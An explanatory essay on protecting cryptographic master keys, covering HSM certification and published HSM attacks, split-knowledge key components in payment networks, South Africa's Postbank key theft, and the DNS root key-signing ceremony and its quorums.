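The DNS root's rules used to require Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, but the operator accepted Level 3 under FIPS 140-3 for the Luna. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) gives two reasons. Constant tamper monitoring needs constant power, which makes the battery a possible single point of failure. And if intruders reached the HSMs, the operator would respond the same way regardless of the HSMs' security level.

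The second reason is weaker than the first. A Level 4 device that had erased itself would be useless to a thief, but a thief with a Level 3 device could spend weeks trying to get through the coating while resolvers around the world were still installing a new trust anchor. The better defence of ICANN's choice is that a thief would first have to get into a guarded site and open a safe.

A certificate also covers less than buyers tend to assume. It applies to one module with one exact version of its firmware (the software built into the device) in one configuration. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that the testing laboratory doesn't examine the application that sends requests to the module, the people who hold the cards or the ceremony that created the keys. Critics of the older versions of the standard also complained that they didn't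 cover attacks through the programming interface, and that one of the approved random number generators contained a backdoor from the US National Security Agency. Certification doesn't guarantee good keys either. The Indian CA eMudhra says that its guessable root keys came from HSMs certified to Level 3, according to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026).

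### Permitted commands in harmful combinations

In the first serious published failures of HSMs, attackers used the device's own commands and left its physical case intact. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that a series of individually permitted commands could produce a result the HSM's designers had meant to forbid.

One example was the Visa Security Module, which banks used to protect PINs in cash machine networks. To set up a key for a cash machine, the module generated two components and combined them using exclusive-or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The bank's computer stored the components in encrypted form, so no programmer could read them. But the module didn't check that the two components were different. A programmer could therefore defeat dual control, without any wrongdoing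 by the custodians, by submitting the same component twice. The resulting key was all zeros, and the programmer could then use other permitted commands to obtain the key behind every customer's PIN.

Anderson's group could not defeat the casing of the IBM 4758, but its standard banking software, which offered about 150 commands, had a similar weakness. A bank could divide a key among three people, expecting that nobody could load a false key unless all three conspired. The first person entered a component with one command, and the other two both used a second command. Since either of them could use that command twice, the first person needed only one accomplice, however many people shared the key.

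A single holder could also do damage by altering their own component. The 4758 gave each key a type and accepted the key only in commands allowed for that type. Because it combined the type with other key material by exclusive-or, the holder could change the finished key's type without knowing the key's value.

IBM suggested testing keys as they were imported. Bond and Anderson objected that the last holder could submit the true key for testing but use an altered version. They preferred a procedure from some copies of the Visa module, in which three officials stand at the machine together, a manager's physical key unlocks it, and the new key becomes active only if the combined components match a check value. The procedure is completed in one session, so no partly assembled key is left for anyone to alter.

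IBM fixed some of these flaws in later models, according to Anderson. Others were harder to remove because new HSMs had to work with old equipment, and because Visa sometimes required new commands that introduced new flaws into every bank's HSMs. Many banks therefore restricted access to their HSMs by other means, and a few companies sell firewalls for HSMs.

The problem extended beyond banking. Most HSM manufacturers support an interface called PKCS #11, and Clulow, in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, found it open to both known and new attacks of this kind. For example, an owner can permit one key both to wrap other keys and to decrypt ordinary data. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they can let a user wrap a private key and then decrypt it, even if that key is marked never to leave the HSM in readable form. Owners can avoid this by dividing the permissions between separate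 accounts. ICANN required PKCS #11 support in the root's new HSM, but that HSM is never connected to a network, so an attacker would have to send the commands from inside the ceremony room.

### Flaws in firmware and casings

*Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) describes how two researchers at Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, took control of an HSM without valid credentials. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over the server containing the HSM card. From that server, they sent the card large numbers of slightly corrupted requests and found 14 flaws in the way its firmware handled memory. One flaw let them run their own code on the card. They could then extract every key, make future random numbers predictable, and install a backdoor that survived firmware updates.

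Ledger didn't name the manufacturer, but Anderson identifies the card as a SafeNet model from Gemalto, which Thales had recently bought. The manufacturer released new firmware that fixed the flaws, but an update would not have been enough for a card that was already compromised.

The researchers also altered the card's login check so that it accepted an administrator without a password. This shows how an HSM's quorum can differ from the one in Shamir's scheme, where the mathematics enforces it. An HSM may contain the whole key and rely on only a few lines of firmware to count the cards, so anyone who can rewrite those lines can set the quorum to zero.

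The best documented recent case concerns Entrust's nShield, a rack-mounted HSM made up of an HSM card inside a larger computer that connects it to a network. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes how someone with physical access could get past the tamper label, open the outer case without leaving evidence, and gain privileged access through a test connector. NIST's *CVE-2025-59702* adds that an attacker with high-level access could falsify the record of tampering.

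Entrust released corrected firmware, versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) says that the testers never reached the HSM card or its keys, that the attack required physical access, and that the company knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. It also advises customers to keep the machines in secure rooms. That is good advice, but tamper evidence is meant for cases where an intruder gets into the room, and an owner who checked the label afterwards might have found nothing wrong.

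A hardware security module cannot protect a private key that someone can calculate from the public key. In December 2026, *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reported that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, a very common type of elliptic-curve key. The report was second-hand and gave no details, and Petersson recommends an orderly move away from P-256. The DNS root key uses RSA, a different method, so breaking P-256 alone would not expose it.

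### When the manufacturer leaves the business

The DNS root's operator originally chose an HSM called the Keyper, the only practical Level 4 product at the time. In April 2023, the operator learned that the manufacturer was leaving the business and would offer no successor (IANA, *Root Zone KSK HSM Update*, 2023). The Keyper had no function for moving a private key to another company's HSM, a restriction that kept thieves from taking the KSK elsewhere but also kept the operator from transferring it to a replacement.

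The operator had enough spare Keypers to last many years, but it didn't want to depend on unsupported equipment, so it decided to replace them, which meant changing the key too. It had been about to create the next KSK on the Keyper and did so that month, but never put that key into service because, as Wessels and Arends explain, the key would have outlived support for the hardware. In 2024 the operator created another KSK on the Luna, and that key took over in October 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's news.

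Replacing the Keyper with the Luna also changed the controls around the key. The Keyper used separate keys for authorizing people and for encrypting backups, whereas the Luna uses one key for both, so the cards at the operator's two sites are identical. ICANN accepted this because each officer's deposit-box key still fits a box at only one site. The separation between sites that the HSM used to enforce now depends on the deposit-box locks. The Luna was still waiting for its FIPS certificate when ICANN wrote its plan, and the revised policy accepts an HSM under review.

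An open design might reduce this kind of dependence. *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, October 2026) presents Microsoft's work on HSM technology that outsiders can inspect. Inspection would help researchers find flaws like those in the Gemalto card, which few people had looked for because HSMs are expensive and owners lock them away. Owners would still need a safe way to move a key from one manufacturer's product to another's.

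Verisign had also used the Keyper to hold the zone signing key. In *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, Wessels (2025) announced that Verisign would switch to a Thales HSM on 1 July 2025. The two organisations that sign the root have therefore moved from one shared supplier to another, and a flaw common to Thales products could expose both keys. ICANN's selection criteria included a solid reputation and long-term viability, and since few manufacturers have both, careful buyers are likely to choose the same one.

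## How payment networks split their keys

A signing key can stay in one HSM and a few backups because everyone else needs only the public key. But a key that protects card PINs has to be in both the device that encrypts a PIN and the device that decrypts it. These devices often belong to different companies, so someone has to transfer the key between them. Traditionally, the sender splits the key into several pieces and sends them on paper to different people, who never see each other's piece.

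### The keys behind one PIN

Suppose a customer of Bank B withdraws money from one of Bank A's cash machines. The keypad is itself a small tamper-resistant device, and it encrypts the PIN before the rest of the machine can read it. Bank A can't check the PIN, so it forwards the encrypted PIN through the card network to Bank B, which issued the card. Bank B doesn't have the keypad's key, so an HSM at Bank A first decrypts the PIN and encrypts it again under a key that Bank A shares with the network. This step is called PIN translation. The network's HSM then translates the PIN again, to a key it shares with Bank B, and Bank B's HSM checks it.

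The PIN is unencrypted for an instant at each stop, but only inside an HSM, because the PCI Security Standards Council does not allow unencrypted PINs outside a secure device. Three of the five standard formats mix the customer's account number into the PIN before encryption. Two customers who both chose 1234 then have different encrypted PINs, so an insider can't find matching PINs by comparing the encrypted versions.

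A bank needs separate keys for every terminal and partner, and it usually keeps them in an ordinary database. They are safe there because an HSM has encrypted them under its master file key, which exists in usable form only inside the bank's HSMs. To translate a PIN from one key to another, the bank's computer sends the HSM the encrypted PIN and both encrypted keys, and the HSM returns the PIN encrypted under the second key without revealing either key to the computer.

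| Key | Who has it | What it encrypts | What a thief could recover with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master file key | One bank's HSMs | The keys in that bank's database | Every key in a copy of the database |
| Zone key-encipherment key | The HSMs of two organisations | New zone PIN keys on their way between the two | Zone PIN keys, from recorded exchanges |
| Zone PIN key | The same two organisations | PINs passing between them | PINs recorded on that link |
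| Terminal master key | One terminal and its bank's HSMs | New PIN keys on their way to the terminal | That terminal's PIN keys |
| Terminal PIN key | The same terminal and HSMs | PINs that customers type there | PINs recorded from that terminal |

The two kinds of PIN key are working keys, which banks can change as often as they like by sending each new one over the network, encrypted under the key above it. There is no key above a bank's master file key, the first zone key it shares with each partner or the first master key in each terminal, so these all have to arrive some other way.

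Many terminals use a new key for every transaction, a method called DUKPT (derived unique key per transaction). The bank keeps a base key, from which it calculates a different starting key for each terminal. The terminal derives its later keys from the starting key and sends a counter with each PIN, so that the bank's HSM can repeat the calculation. Breaking into one terminal reveals nothing about the others, but a thief with the base key could calculate the keys of every terminal that depends on it. The Council's rules therefore bar base keys from terminals. Banks must also divide their terminals among several base keys, for instance by region or manufacturer.

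### Carrying a key in three envelopes

Version 3.1 of the PIN rules, which the PCI Security Standards Council published in March 2021, covers almost every step a bank and a card network take to set up their first zone key.

An HSM at Bank A generates three random numbers, called key components, each as long as the finished key. Each component has its own custodian. Staff print the components in a room with solid walls, on an offline printer used for nothing else. People can enter only in pairs, and an alarm goes off if anyone stays inside alone for more than 30 seconds. Each component goes straight into a sealed mailer or tamper-evident packaging, so that only its custodian can read it. The staff then destroy the waste paper and the printer ribbon, because someone could read the numbers from either. Cameras record the door, the safes and the equipment, but must not capture anyone typing a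 password. People who can enter the room must not have access to the recordings.

Bank A must not send all the components with the same courier, even on different days, because one dishonest courier employee could then open them all. Each component travels in a numbered bag, and Bank A tells the network the numbers separately. A thief who cut open a bag would need a replacement with the same number to avoid detection.

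At the receiving organisation, three custodians check the bags. Each in turn opens an envelope just before using it and enters the component out of the others' sight. The device combines the three components into the key, which nobody at either organisation ever sees.

If a bag shows signs of tampering, the custodians must investigate. They must replace the key, and any keys encrypted under it, if one person could have learned the whole key, so a single opened envelope doesn't necessarily require replacement. This rule is mathematically sound, but a cautious bank would replace the key anyway, because a thief would then need only two more envelopes instead of three.

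### Why two components reveal nothing

The device combines the components by exclusive-or (XOR), writing 0 where two binary digits match and 1 where they differ. Real keys have 112 binary digits or more, but eight are enough to show how it works:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| First custodian's component | 10110010 |
| Second custodian's component | 01101100 |
| First two combined | 11011110 |
| Third custodian's component | 11100101 |
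| Finished key | 00111011 |

The first digits of the three components are 1, 0 and 1. The first two differ, which gives 1. This matches the third, so the first digit of the key is 0. The custodians can enter their components in any order and get the same key.

If the first two custodians conspire, they can calculate 11011110, and they know that the key is this number combined with the third component. The key would be 11011110 if the third component were 00000000, and 00000000 if it were 11011110. Each of the 256 possible third components gives a different key, and since the HSM chose the component at random, all 256 keys are equally likely. The conspirators therefore know no more about the key than someone who has never seen an envelope. The same is true of the other two pairs.

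The drawback of this arithmetic is that losing one component can also mean losing the key. If the third custodian's envelope burns and there is no other copy of that component or of the key, the two honest custodians who remain know no more about the key than the two conspirators did. They could try all 256 possible eight-digit keys, but a 128-digit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possibilities, which is too many to try.

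Cutting the key in half would be simpler, but each holder would then have only the other half to guess, as with the four-digit key 7305. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a 16-character hexadecimal key cut in half. Each holder is missing only eight characters, or 32 bits, which leaves at most 4.3 billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer could try them all in minutes. The rules therefore forbid making a key by joining pieces end to end, and they require that nobody can work out any digit of the key without all the components.

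The same rules permit this method for passwords on key-loading devices that accept only one. The Council lets two custodians each keep half of the password, provided that each half has at least five characters. Splitting a password is easier to defend than splitting a key, because someone with half a password has to type each guess into a device that a colleague may be guarding, rather than testing guesses at full speed and unseen on a private computer. Even so, a split password is weaker than two full passwords.

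### Confirming the key without showing it

XOR accepts any input, so if the third custodian misreads the last digit and types 11100100, the device produces 00111010, which is wrong but still a valid key. Nobody would notice until the network tried to decrypt a PIN from Bank A and got nonsense.

The custodians guard against this with a check value. The device uses the new key to encrypt a block of zeros and displays the first few characters of the result, which the custodians compare with the value that Bank A recorded. A good cipher gives a completely different result when even one digit of the key changes, so a wrong key has only about one chance in 17 million of matching the traditional check value of six hexadecimal characters. For keys used with AES, the newer of the two permitted ciphers, the PCI Security Standards Council requires a slightly different calculation that can give up to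 ten characters.

Each component can also have its own check value, which lets the custodians find out who made a typing error without showing each other their numbers. Publishing a check value adds little risk because the encryption is impractical to reverse. An attacker can only try keys one at a time and see which ones produce the same value.

Auditors use check values to look for reused keys. Each pair of organisations must share a key that neither uses with anyone else, and each terminal must have its own. An auditor can't ask to see the keys, but two keys can't be the same if their check values, calculated in the same way, are different. The auditor also compares the check values with those of well-known test keys, in case one is still in use.

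Comparing check values also exposes a custodian who deliberately alters a component, which was one of the ways Bond and Anderson found to defeat the IBM 4758's controls. It does not reveal whether someone has copied the key.

### All the components or only some of them

Three XOR components form a three-of-three quorum. In the earlier comparison of quorums, this arrangement did worst for keys that are hard to replace. Payment networks can accept it partly because many of their keys are easy to replace. If the network loses a component of its zone key, the two organisations can generate another key and send new envelopes. Losing every usable copy of a master file key would be far worse, because nobody could then read the keys in the bank's database.

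Banks can also assign more than one person to a component, since the PCI Security Standards Council allows each component to have a set of authorised custodians and designated backups. Suppose two people each keep a copy of each of the three components, making six people in all. As before, assume that each person is available on 90% of days, 5% of people are corrupt, and each copy has a 5% chance of permanent loss. The six people could instead hold shares made by Shamir's method, with any four able to rebuild the key.

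| Arrangement | Able to act on a given day | Enough corrupt holders to misuse the key | Key lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three components, one custodian each | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three components, two custodians each | 97.0% | 0.093% | 0.75% |
| 4-of-6 shares | 98.4% | 0.009% | 0.22% |

Doubling the custodians makes the components much more dependable, but it also makes theft about seven times as likely, because a thief can now corrupt either of two people for each component. The four-of-six quorum uses the same number of people and is better in every column. But XOR is simpler. Two machines from different manufacturers will get the same answer, and a programmer can write the procedure in one line with little risk of error. A bank that exchanges keys with many partners may reasonably value that simplicity more than the figures in the last row.

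The Council accepts threshold sharing if the bank uses a recognised scheme such as Shamir's. Its main condition is that nobody may ever have enough shares to rebuild the key alone, counting any they held in the past. Under a two-of-three scheme, a custodian who gave up share A can't later receive share B, because they might remember A. But the Council lets one person hold two shares in a three-of-five scheme. Two people can then rebuild the key, so "three-of-five" in a bank's documents may not mean that three people are needed.

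### Binding a key to its purpose

Splitting a key protects it on the way into an HSM. Once the key is in the database, encrypted under the master file key, the danger is that someone will present it to the HSM as a different kind of key. Several published attacks on HSMs worked this way. An insider who can get the HSM to treat a PIN key as a key for decrypting ordinary data can use it to decrypt PINs.

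The remedy is the key block, a package containing the encrypted key, a label stating what the key is for, and a code that the HSM calculates from both. If someone edits the label, the code no longer matches and the HSM rejects the package. The code also stops anyone from replacing part of the key undetected. Triple DES, the older permitted cipher, uses two or three shorter keys joined end to end, and without a code an insider might replace one of them with a value they knew.

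The PCI Security Standards Council introduced key blocks in stages. Processing companies had to use them for their own databases and internal connections from June 2019, and for links to the card networks from January 2023. Merchants' systems, shop terminals and cash machines followed in January 2025. TR-31, a document from X9, the American committee for financial standards, defines the main format.

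X9 also wrote much of the material on which the PIN rules are based. The three parts of its standard X9.24 cover the handling of secret keys, the use of public-key methods to distribute them, and DUKPT. The international counterpart is ISO 11568. ISO (2023) describes the current edition as covering every phase of a retail payment key's life, from generation to destruction, whether people or machines handle the key. In 2018 the PCI Security Standards Council (2018) merged its PIN rules with X9's TR-39 so that the industry had one set.

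The PIN rules turn these standards into tests that an assessor can carry out, while the card brands decide who must comply and by when. Throughout the rules, dual control and split knowledge require at least two people. Compromising a key while it is being generated must require collusion between at least two trusted people, and a device may release an unencrypted key to another device only after identifying two authorised people. The DNS root uses larger quorums, but a payment network has far more keys to protect and far more places to load them.

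### Loading a key without custodians

Custodians used to have to visit each cash machine to load its first master key. A bank with 1,000 machines and two components per key would need 2,000 envelopes, and pairs of trustworthy people to take them to sites such as petrol stations and shopping centres. The PCI Security Standards Council forbids shortcuts such as reading components aloud over the telephone, leaving them on voicemail or writing them in manuals. Assessors also have to open a sample of cash machines to check that nobody has taped a component inside.

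Remote key loading replaces the visits with public-key cryptography. The terminal has its own key pair, and a CA, often run by the manufacturer, issues a certificate confirming which public key belongs to it. The bank's HSM has a certificate too. Each side checks the other's, and the HSM then generates a terminal master key, encrypts it with the terminal's public key, signs the package and sends it over the network. Only that terminal can decrypt it. Another X9 document, TR-34, describes a way to do this. For later replacements, the bank can encrypt the new master key under the old one. If someone has compromised the terminal, the bank must instead take the terminal's keys out of use.

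No custodian sees any part of the key, so no one has to print or carry it, and no one can mistype it. But whoever controls the CA's private key could now certify a false terminal, and a bank might send it real keys. The payment industry in effect has root keys of its own, so the Council's rules also cover the root and intermediate keys of manufacturers that run such systems. The rules require the manufacturer to install the root certificate directly in the PIN pad, because a terminal that accepted a new root over the network could trust an impostor.

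Paper and unencrypted keys have been slow to disappear. ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC updates PIN security standard* (2018) reported that the rules would phase out loading unencrypted keys into secure devices and using ordinary computers to load them. Yet version 3.1 of the standard still contains detailed instructions for envelopes and couriers. Even Amazon Web Services has added a physical key exchange service to its payment system, so that customers whose HSMs are in the cloud can work with partners who still send key components.

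### The Postbank master key

Payment security incidents come from key handling much more often than from weak algorithms, according to usd's *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026). usd is a German company that audits key handling, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the theft of a master key from South Africa's Postbank is consistent with it. The Council has since written a separate standard for key management operations and published the final version in September 2026. It supplements the PIN rules, and organisations can't yet be certified under it.

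Postbank is the banking division of the South African post office, and its customers include millions of social grant recipients. The public story comes from leaked internal documents that the country's *Sunday Times* reported on in June 2020. Other outlets mostly repeated its account.

The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020) reports that the key was apparently exposed in July 2018, while Postbank was moving to another data centre. That December, employees printed the whole master key in readable form at the old data centre in Pretoria and took the paper. An internal security audit found that they used the key between March and December 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key*. They made more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions, and Finextra's *Rogue Postbank employees steal master encryption key*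 reports that most involved the cards of people on social benefits.

Security Boulevard's *Copied master key forces South African bank to replace 12 million cards* (2020) puts the theft at more than $3.2 million, while The Paypers gives about $3.35 million, a difference small enough for exchange rates to explain. That is roughly $130 per transaction. One of the leaked reports estimated that replacing 12 million cards would cost about 1 billion rand, according to Schneier on Security's *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (2020), or $58 million, according to CPO Magazine's *South Africa’s Postbank Replaces 12 Million Bank Cards After Internal Security Breach*. If the bank's internal forecast was about right, replacing the cards cost some 17 or 18 times as much as the fraud.

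The documents also made the stronger claim that the key gave anyone who had it "unfettered access" to the bank's systems and the power to rewrite account balances, which is probably too simple. If the stolen key was Postbank's master file key, a thief could have used it to decrypt every other key in a copy of the bank's key database, which an insider might well have been able to get. But the thief would also have needed access to the separate systems that hold balances. The description of the key as a "36-digit" code is also puzzling, because the usual key lengths come to 32 or 48 hexadecimal characters. The extra four characters might have been a check value printed next to a 32-character key.

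Split knowledge is the control that most clearly failed at Postbank. Under the PIN rules, staff may print a component for its custodian, but nobody may print a complete key, and no one person should ever be able to obtain one. The rules apply to banks as acquirers, so they may not have covered a key that Postbank used only to issue cards, but the principle is the same for any master key. A complete key evidently existed somewhere that employees could print it from. This could plausibly have happened during the move between data centres, since a bank has to load its keys into the HSMs at the new site, and staff in a hurry may find it easier to copy a whole key than to gather several custodians with their envelopes.

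Dual control might not have prevented the theft. The reports blame a group of employees, and a rule requiring two people at the printer fails if both are involved. If the key had been split into proper components, the thieves would have needed help from every custodian or access to all their envelopes, and recruiting other colleagues would not have helped.

Postbank was also slow to respond. The first known fraud came about three months after the printing, and replacing the key in that time might have prevented the theft. The thieves used the old key for the rest of 2019, and news that the bank had to replace its cards came about 18 months after the printing. The PIN rules call for replacing a key once an organisation confirms that one person could know it, but according to Security Boulevard the breach went unnoticed for months.

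The size of the replacement bill reflects where the dependent keys were stored. A bank can send a new working key to a terminal in seconds, but a chip card carries secrets derived from the issuer's keys and is offline most of the time. If Postbank's cards depended on the stolen key in this way, as the decision to replace them all suggests, the bank could not change the key without giving every customer a new card.

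## The ceremony that signs the DNS root

The custodians of the DNS root's key signing key (KSK) work in front of cameras, whereas Postbank guarded its master key in private and the public learned of the theft from leaked documents. About four times a year, staff take an HSM containing the key out of a safe and outside volunteers unlock it, while anyone can watch live online. The staff do most of the work, and the volunteers control less than press reports tend to suggest.

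### Who holds which key

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, generates, guards and uses the KSK. PTI carries out the coordinating work known as the IANA functions and publishes its rules under the name IANA. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), PTI uses ICANN's staff and premises for this work.

Verisign holds the zone signing key (ZSK) and maintains the root zone, the file that tells resolvers where to find the servers for .com, .jp and every other top-level domain. If the operator of .jp wants to change one of its servers, it sends a request to PTI. After PTI checks the request, Verisign makes the change, signs the new data with the ZSK and sends the file to the twelve organisations that run the root servers. Verisign signs the zone every day without the KSK, which PTI needs only to sign the short list of keys that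 resolvers should accept for the root.

IANA doesn't let anyone help control both the KSK and the ZSK. This separation also limits Verisign, because resolvers accept its ZSK only while it has a current KSK signature, and each signature expires after three weeks.

### Who is in the room

The roles that IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* treats as the minimum for a ceremony come to thirteen people:

| Role | People | Part in the ceremony |
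|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Carries out the script and holds a "guard key" that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | 1 | Checks the administrator's work and records any departure from the script |
| Second administrator and second witness | 2 | Stay in the ceremony room while the first pair is in the safe room |
| Safe controllers | 2 | Each know the combination of one safe |
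| Crypto officers | 3 | Each hold the key to one deposit box |
| Security operations | 1 | Plans the ceremony and brings in Verisign's request |
| System administrator | 1 | Runs the door controls and the cameras |
| Verisign's representative | 1 | Confirms that the request is genuine |
| Auditor | 1 | Checks the ceremony for an outside audit firm |

Eight of the thirteen are staff, and the crypto officers, the auditor and Verisign's representative come from outside. IANA tries to have a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the others can't finish, and four attended in April 2025, according to an account one of them wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American address registry. Another officer, Ondřej Filip, recorded that a ceremony in May 2022 involved 14 people and lasted six hours, though it included extra work such as issuing new cards.

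### From the safes to the signature

PTI has two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and the ceremonies normally alternate between them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets the access rules. Authorised staff can walk alone through the outer areas, but they may enter or stay in the ceremony room only in pairs, a rule IANA calls dual occupancy. The safes are in a cage that opens only from the ceremony room, and an administrator and an internal witness must unlock it together. Everyone else needs an escort, including the crypto officers.

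The equipment safe holds the HSMs, and the credentials safe holds the cards that unlock them. The administrator and the witness take a safe controller into the cage to open the equipment safe, and a different controller opens the credentials safe. Nobody may be a controller for both safes or at both sites, so a dishonest controller of the equipment safe could reach an HSM but not the cards.

The credentials safe contains a row of deposit boxes, one for each crypto officer. As in a bank, a box opens only if the administrator turns the guard key and the officer turns their own key. Each box holds a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag. The officers check the seals and serial numbers, as custodians do with the bags that carry payment keys.

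Back in the ceremony room, the administrator starts a laptop from a DVD, which malware can't alter, and connects it to the HSM. Inserting the three officers' cards one at a time unlocks the HSM. The administrator then plugs in a USB stick containing Verisign's key signing request, a file that lists the keys Verisign wants signed for the next quarter.

The people in the room must now check that this is the file Verisign sent. If a staff member had replaced it with a request containing their own ZSK, the HSM would sign that too. The signing program automatically confirms that whoever made the request has the private key for the ZSK, and it looks for a link to the previous quarter's request.

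For the other check, the program calculates a hash of the file and displays it as 32 words, one for each byte, which would be different if the file had been changed. Verisign's representative shows identification and proof of employment, then reads aloud the words for the file that Verisign sent, while the officers and everyone else compare them with the screen. According to Verisign, the list for the last quarter of 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".

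This comparison protects the request only on its way from Verisign to the HSM. If an intruder slipped a false key into the request before Verisign calculated the hash, the words would still match, and everyone in the room would unknowingly confirm the false key. The comparison also depends on the laptop, since altered software could show the right words and sign something else. IANA therefore publishes a copy of the laptop's operating system, with its hash, for outsiders to check for anything suspicious.

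Once the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The result goes onto a USB stick, and PTI usually sends it to Verisign the next day. The staff shut down the HSM and put it, the laptop and the cards into new numbered bags, which go back into the safes and deposit boxes. Nobody may leave until this is finished. If something goes wrong, the administrator consults the internal witness and decides what to do, and the staff have to treat it as an incident. PTI keeps the following day free in case the ceremony has to continue.

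### Three months of signatures

One ceremony produces enough signatures for a quarter of a year. Verisign's request divides the quarter into nine ten-day slots, the last a day or two longer when necessary, and lists the set of keys to publish in each. The KSK signs each set separately. In most slots the set contains one ZSK, but in the first and last slots it contains two, because Verisign changes its ZSK every quarter and resolvers need time to fetch the new one.

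Each signature is valid for 21 days. For the last quarter of 2022, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October and the second from 11 October to 1 November. If Verisign had been late in publishing the second, it would have had 11 days before resolvers started to reject the first.

A single signature covering the whole quarter would be simpler but more dangerous. Nobody can revoke a signature, so if a thief stole the ZSK and Verisign replaced it, the thief could keep showing resolvers the old key set, with its genuine signature, until the signature expired. A 21-day limit shortens that period, but the protection is incomplete because the signatures for later slots already exist and may cover the same stolen key. PTI and Verisign therefore have to keep those signatures secret until Verisign publishes them.

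PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it serves. The latest one, on 12 November 2026, was 50 days before. Verisign already held signatures valid until about 10 January 2027, so a failed ceremony would have left 59 days to try again. While replacing the KSK in 2026, the staff also signed alternative versions of each quarter's key sets so that Verisign could proceed, wait or go back to the old key without another ceremony.

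The participants confirm a key, which Verisign can then use to sign whatever goes into the root zone. They don't approve the zone's contents, and they couldn't, because on 12 November nobody knew what changes Verisign would have to sign in January and February. If PTI and Verisign gave in to pressure to delete a country's domain, the crypto officers would have no vote on it and might learn of it only from news reports.

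The officers could boycott the next ceremony, but this would be a poor way to exert pressure. At least five of the seven officers at each site would have to stay away, ten in all, and the staff could still force open the deposit boxes. If the boycott succeeded, the signatures would expire and every resolver that checks them would stop getting valid answers for all domains, not only the one in dispute.

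### One PIN for every card

All the officers' smartcards share a published PIN, 11223344. A secret PIN would protect only against someone who had a card without its owner's cooperation, and IANA focuses on preventing that by having the officers handle the cards only in front of witnesses and never take them home.

Secret PINs would also make it more likely that the key becomes unusable. Each site holds two ceremonies a year, and three or four of its seven officers attend each one, so an officer uses their card about once a year. Some would forget a PIN they needed so rarely, and others would write it down. Without secret PINs, when an officer resigns, the card can stay where it is while the staff change the lock on the box, and the successor doesn't need to learn a secret.

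A thief who stole an officer's deposit-box key would still have to get into a guarded building, and the staff can replace the lock. The weakness is that the cards are always on the operator's premises. Staff already know the PIN, and IANA's rules allow them to force a box open when an officer's key is unavailable. Dishonest staff with access to the cage and both safes could therefore, in principle, obtain three cards without any officers.

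The evidence they would leave should deter them. The building automatically logs and films entries, the boxes would have damaged locks, and the bags would have the wrong numbers. The officers' locks therefore serve partly to detect misuse, although on paper they appear only to prevent it.

### Two different quorums

Outside volunteers belong to one of two groups, and accounts of the ceremony often confuse them.

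| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Seven at each site, fourteen in all | Seven, serving both sites |
| Quorum | Three | Five |
| What each person keeps | The key to a deposit box at the site | A share of the key that encrypts the backups |
| Where the smartcard is | In that deposit box | In a bank deposit box or similar place near the holder |
| When PTI needs them | At every ceremony | When it has to rebuild the backup key |

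Three crypto officers can unlock a working HSM. They hold no part of the KSK, which is stored whole inside the HSM.

The share holders protect against the loss of the machines. Both sites keep copies of the KSK, encrypted under a key that PTI has divided among the share holders. If both HSMs at a site failed, five share holders could use their cards to restore that key to a new HSM, which could then decrypt a copy of the KSK. IANA's procedure also requires three crypto officers to be present. For the newer Luna machines, IANA's 2025 practice statement allows either five share holders or five crypto officers to carry out the recovery.

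Five dishonest share holders could rebuild the backup key outside the facility, but the encrypted copies it decrypts are in the equipment safe. To get them, the share holders would also need an administrator, an internal witness and a safe controller.

A higher quorum makes sense for the shares. PTI has to gather the crypto officers on a fixed date every quarter, and whatever they unlock stays in a room full of witnesses. PTI may never need the share holders, so it can wait for five of them. Anyone who combined enough shares with a stolen backup would have a copy of the KSK that they could use anywhere, unseen. The main danger to the shares is that nobody touches them for years and some go missing unnoticed, so IANA asks every holder to prove once a year that they still have theirs.

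### The chance of a conspiracy

Under the normal rules, it takes seven people to get an unlocked HSM: an administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. IANA says it chose its combinations of roles so that, if 5% of people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people to fill every role in a combination is below one in a million.

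If a site has two administrators, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 9.75%. The chance is the same for its two internal witnesses and for the two people who know each safe's combination, so the chance that all four pairs include a dishonest person is about one in 11,000. The chance that three or more of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is 0.38%. Multiplying these two chances gives roughly one in three million, well within IANA's limit.

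IANA would prefer to have four administrators and four internal witnesses, and it lets them serve at both sites. An attacker would then have more people to choose from, which would raise the chance at each site to about one in 800,000. That is slightly over the limit, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

The assumption of independence matters far more. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers all answer to the same employer. If someone could give orders to all of them, or deceive them all in the same way, only the crypto officers would be independent, and the chance of finding three dishonest ones would be about one in 270. If those in charge were also willing to break into the boxes, they wouldn't need the officers. IANA checks the background of everyone in a trusted role at least every five years, including their employment and finances where the law allows. These checks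 may identify an employee with large debts, but they wouldn't reveal an order from management.

### The story of the seven keyholders

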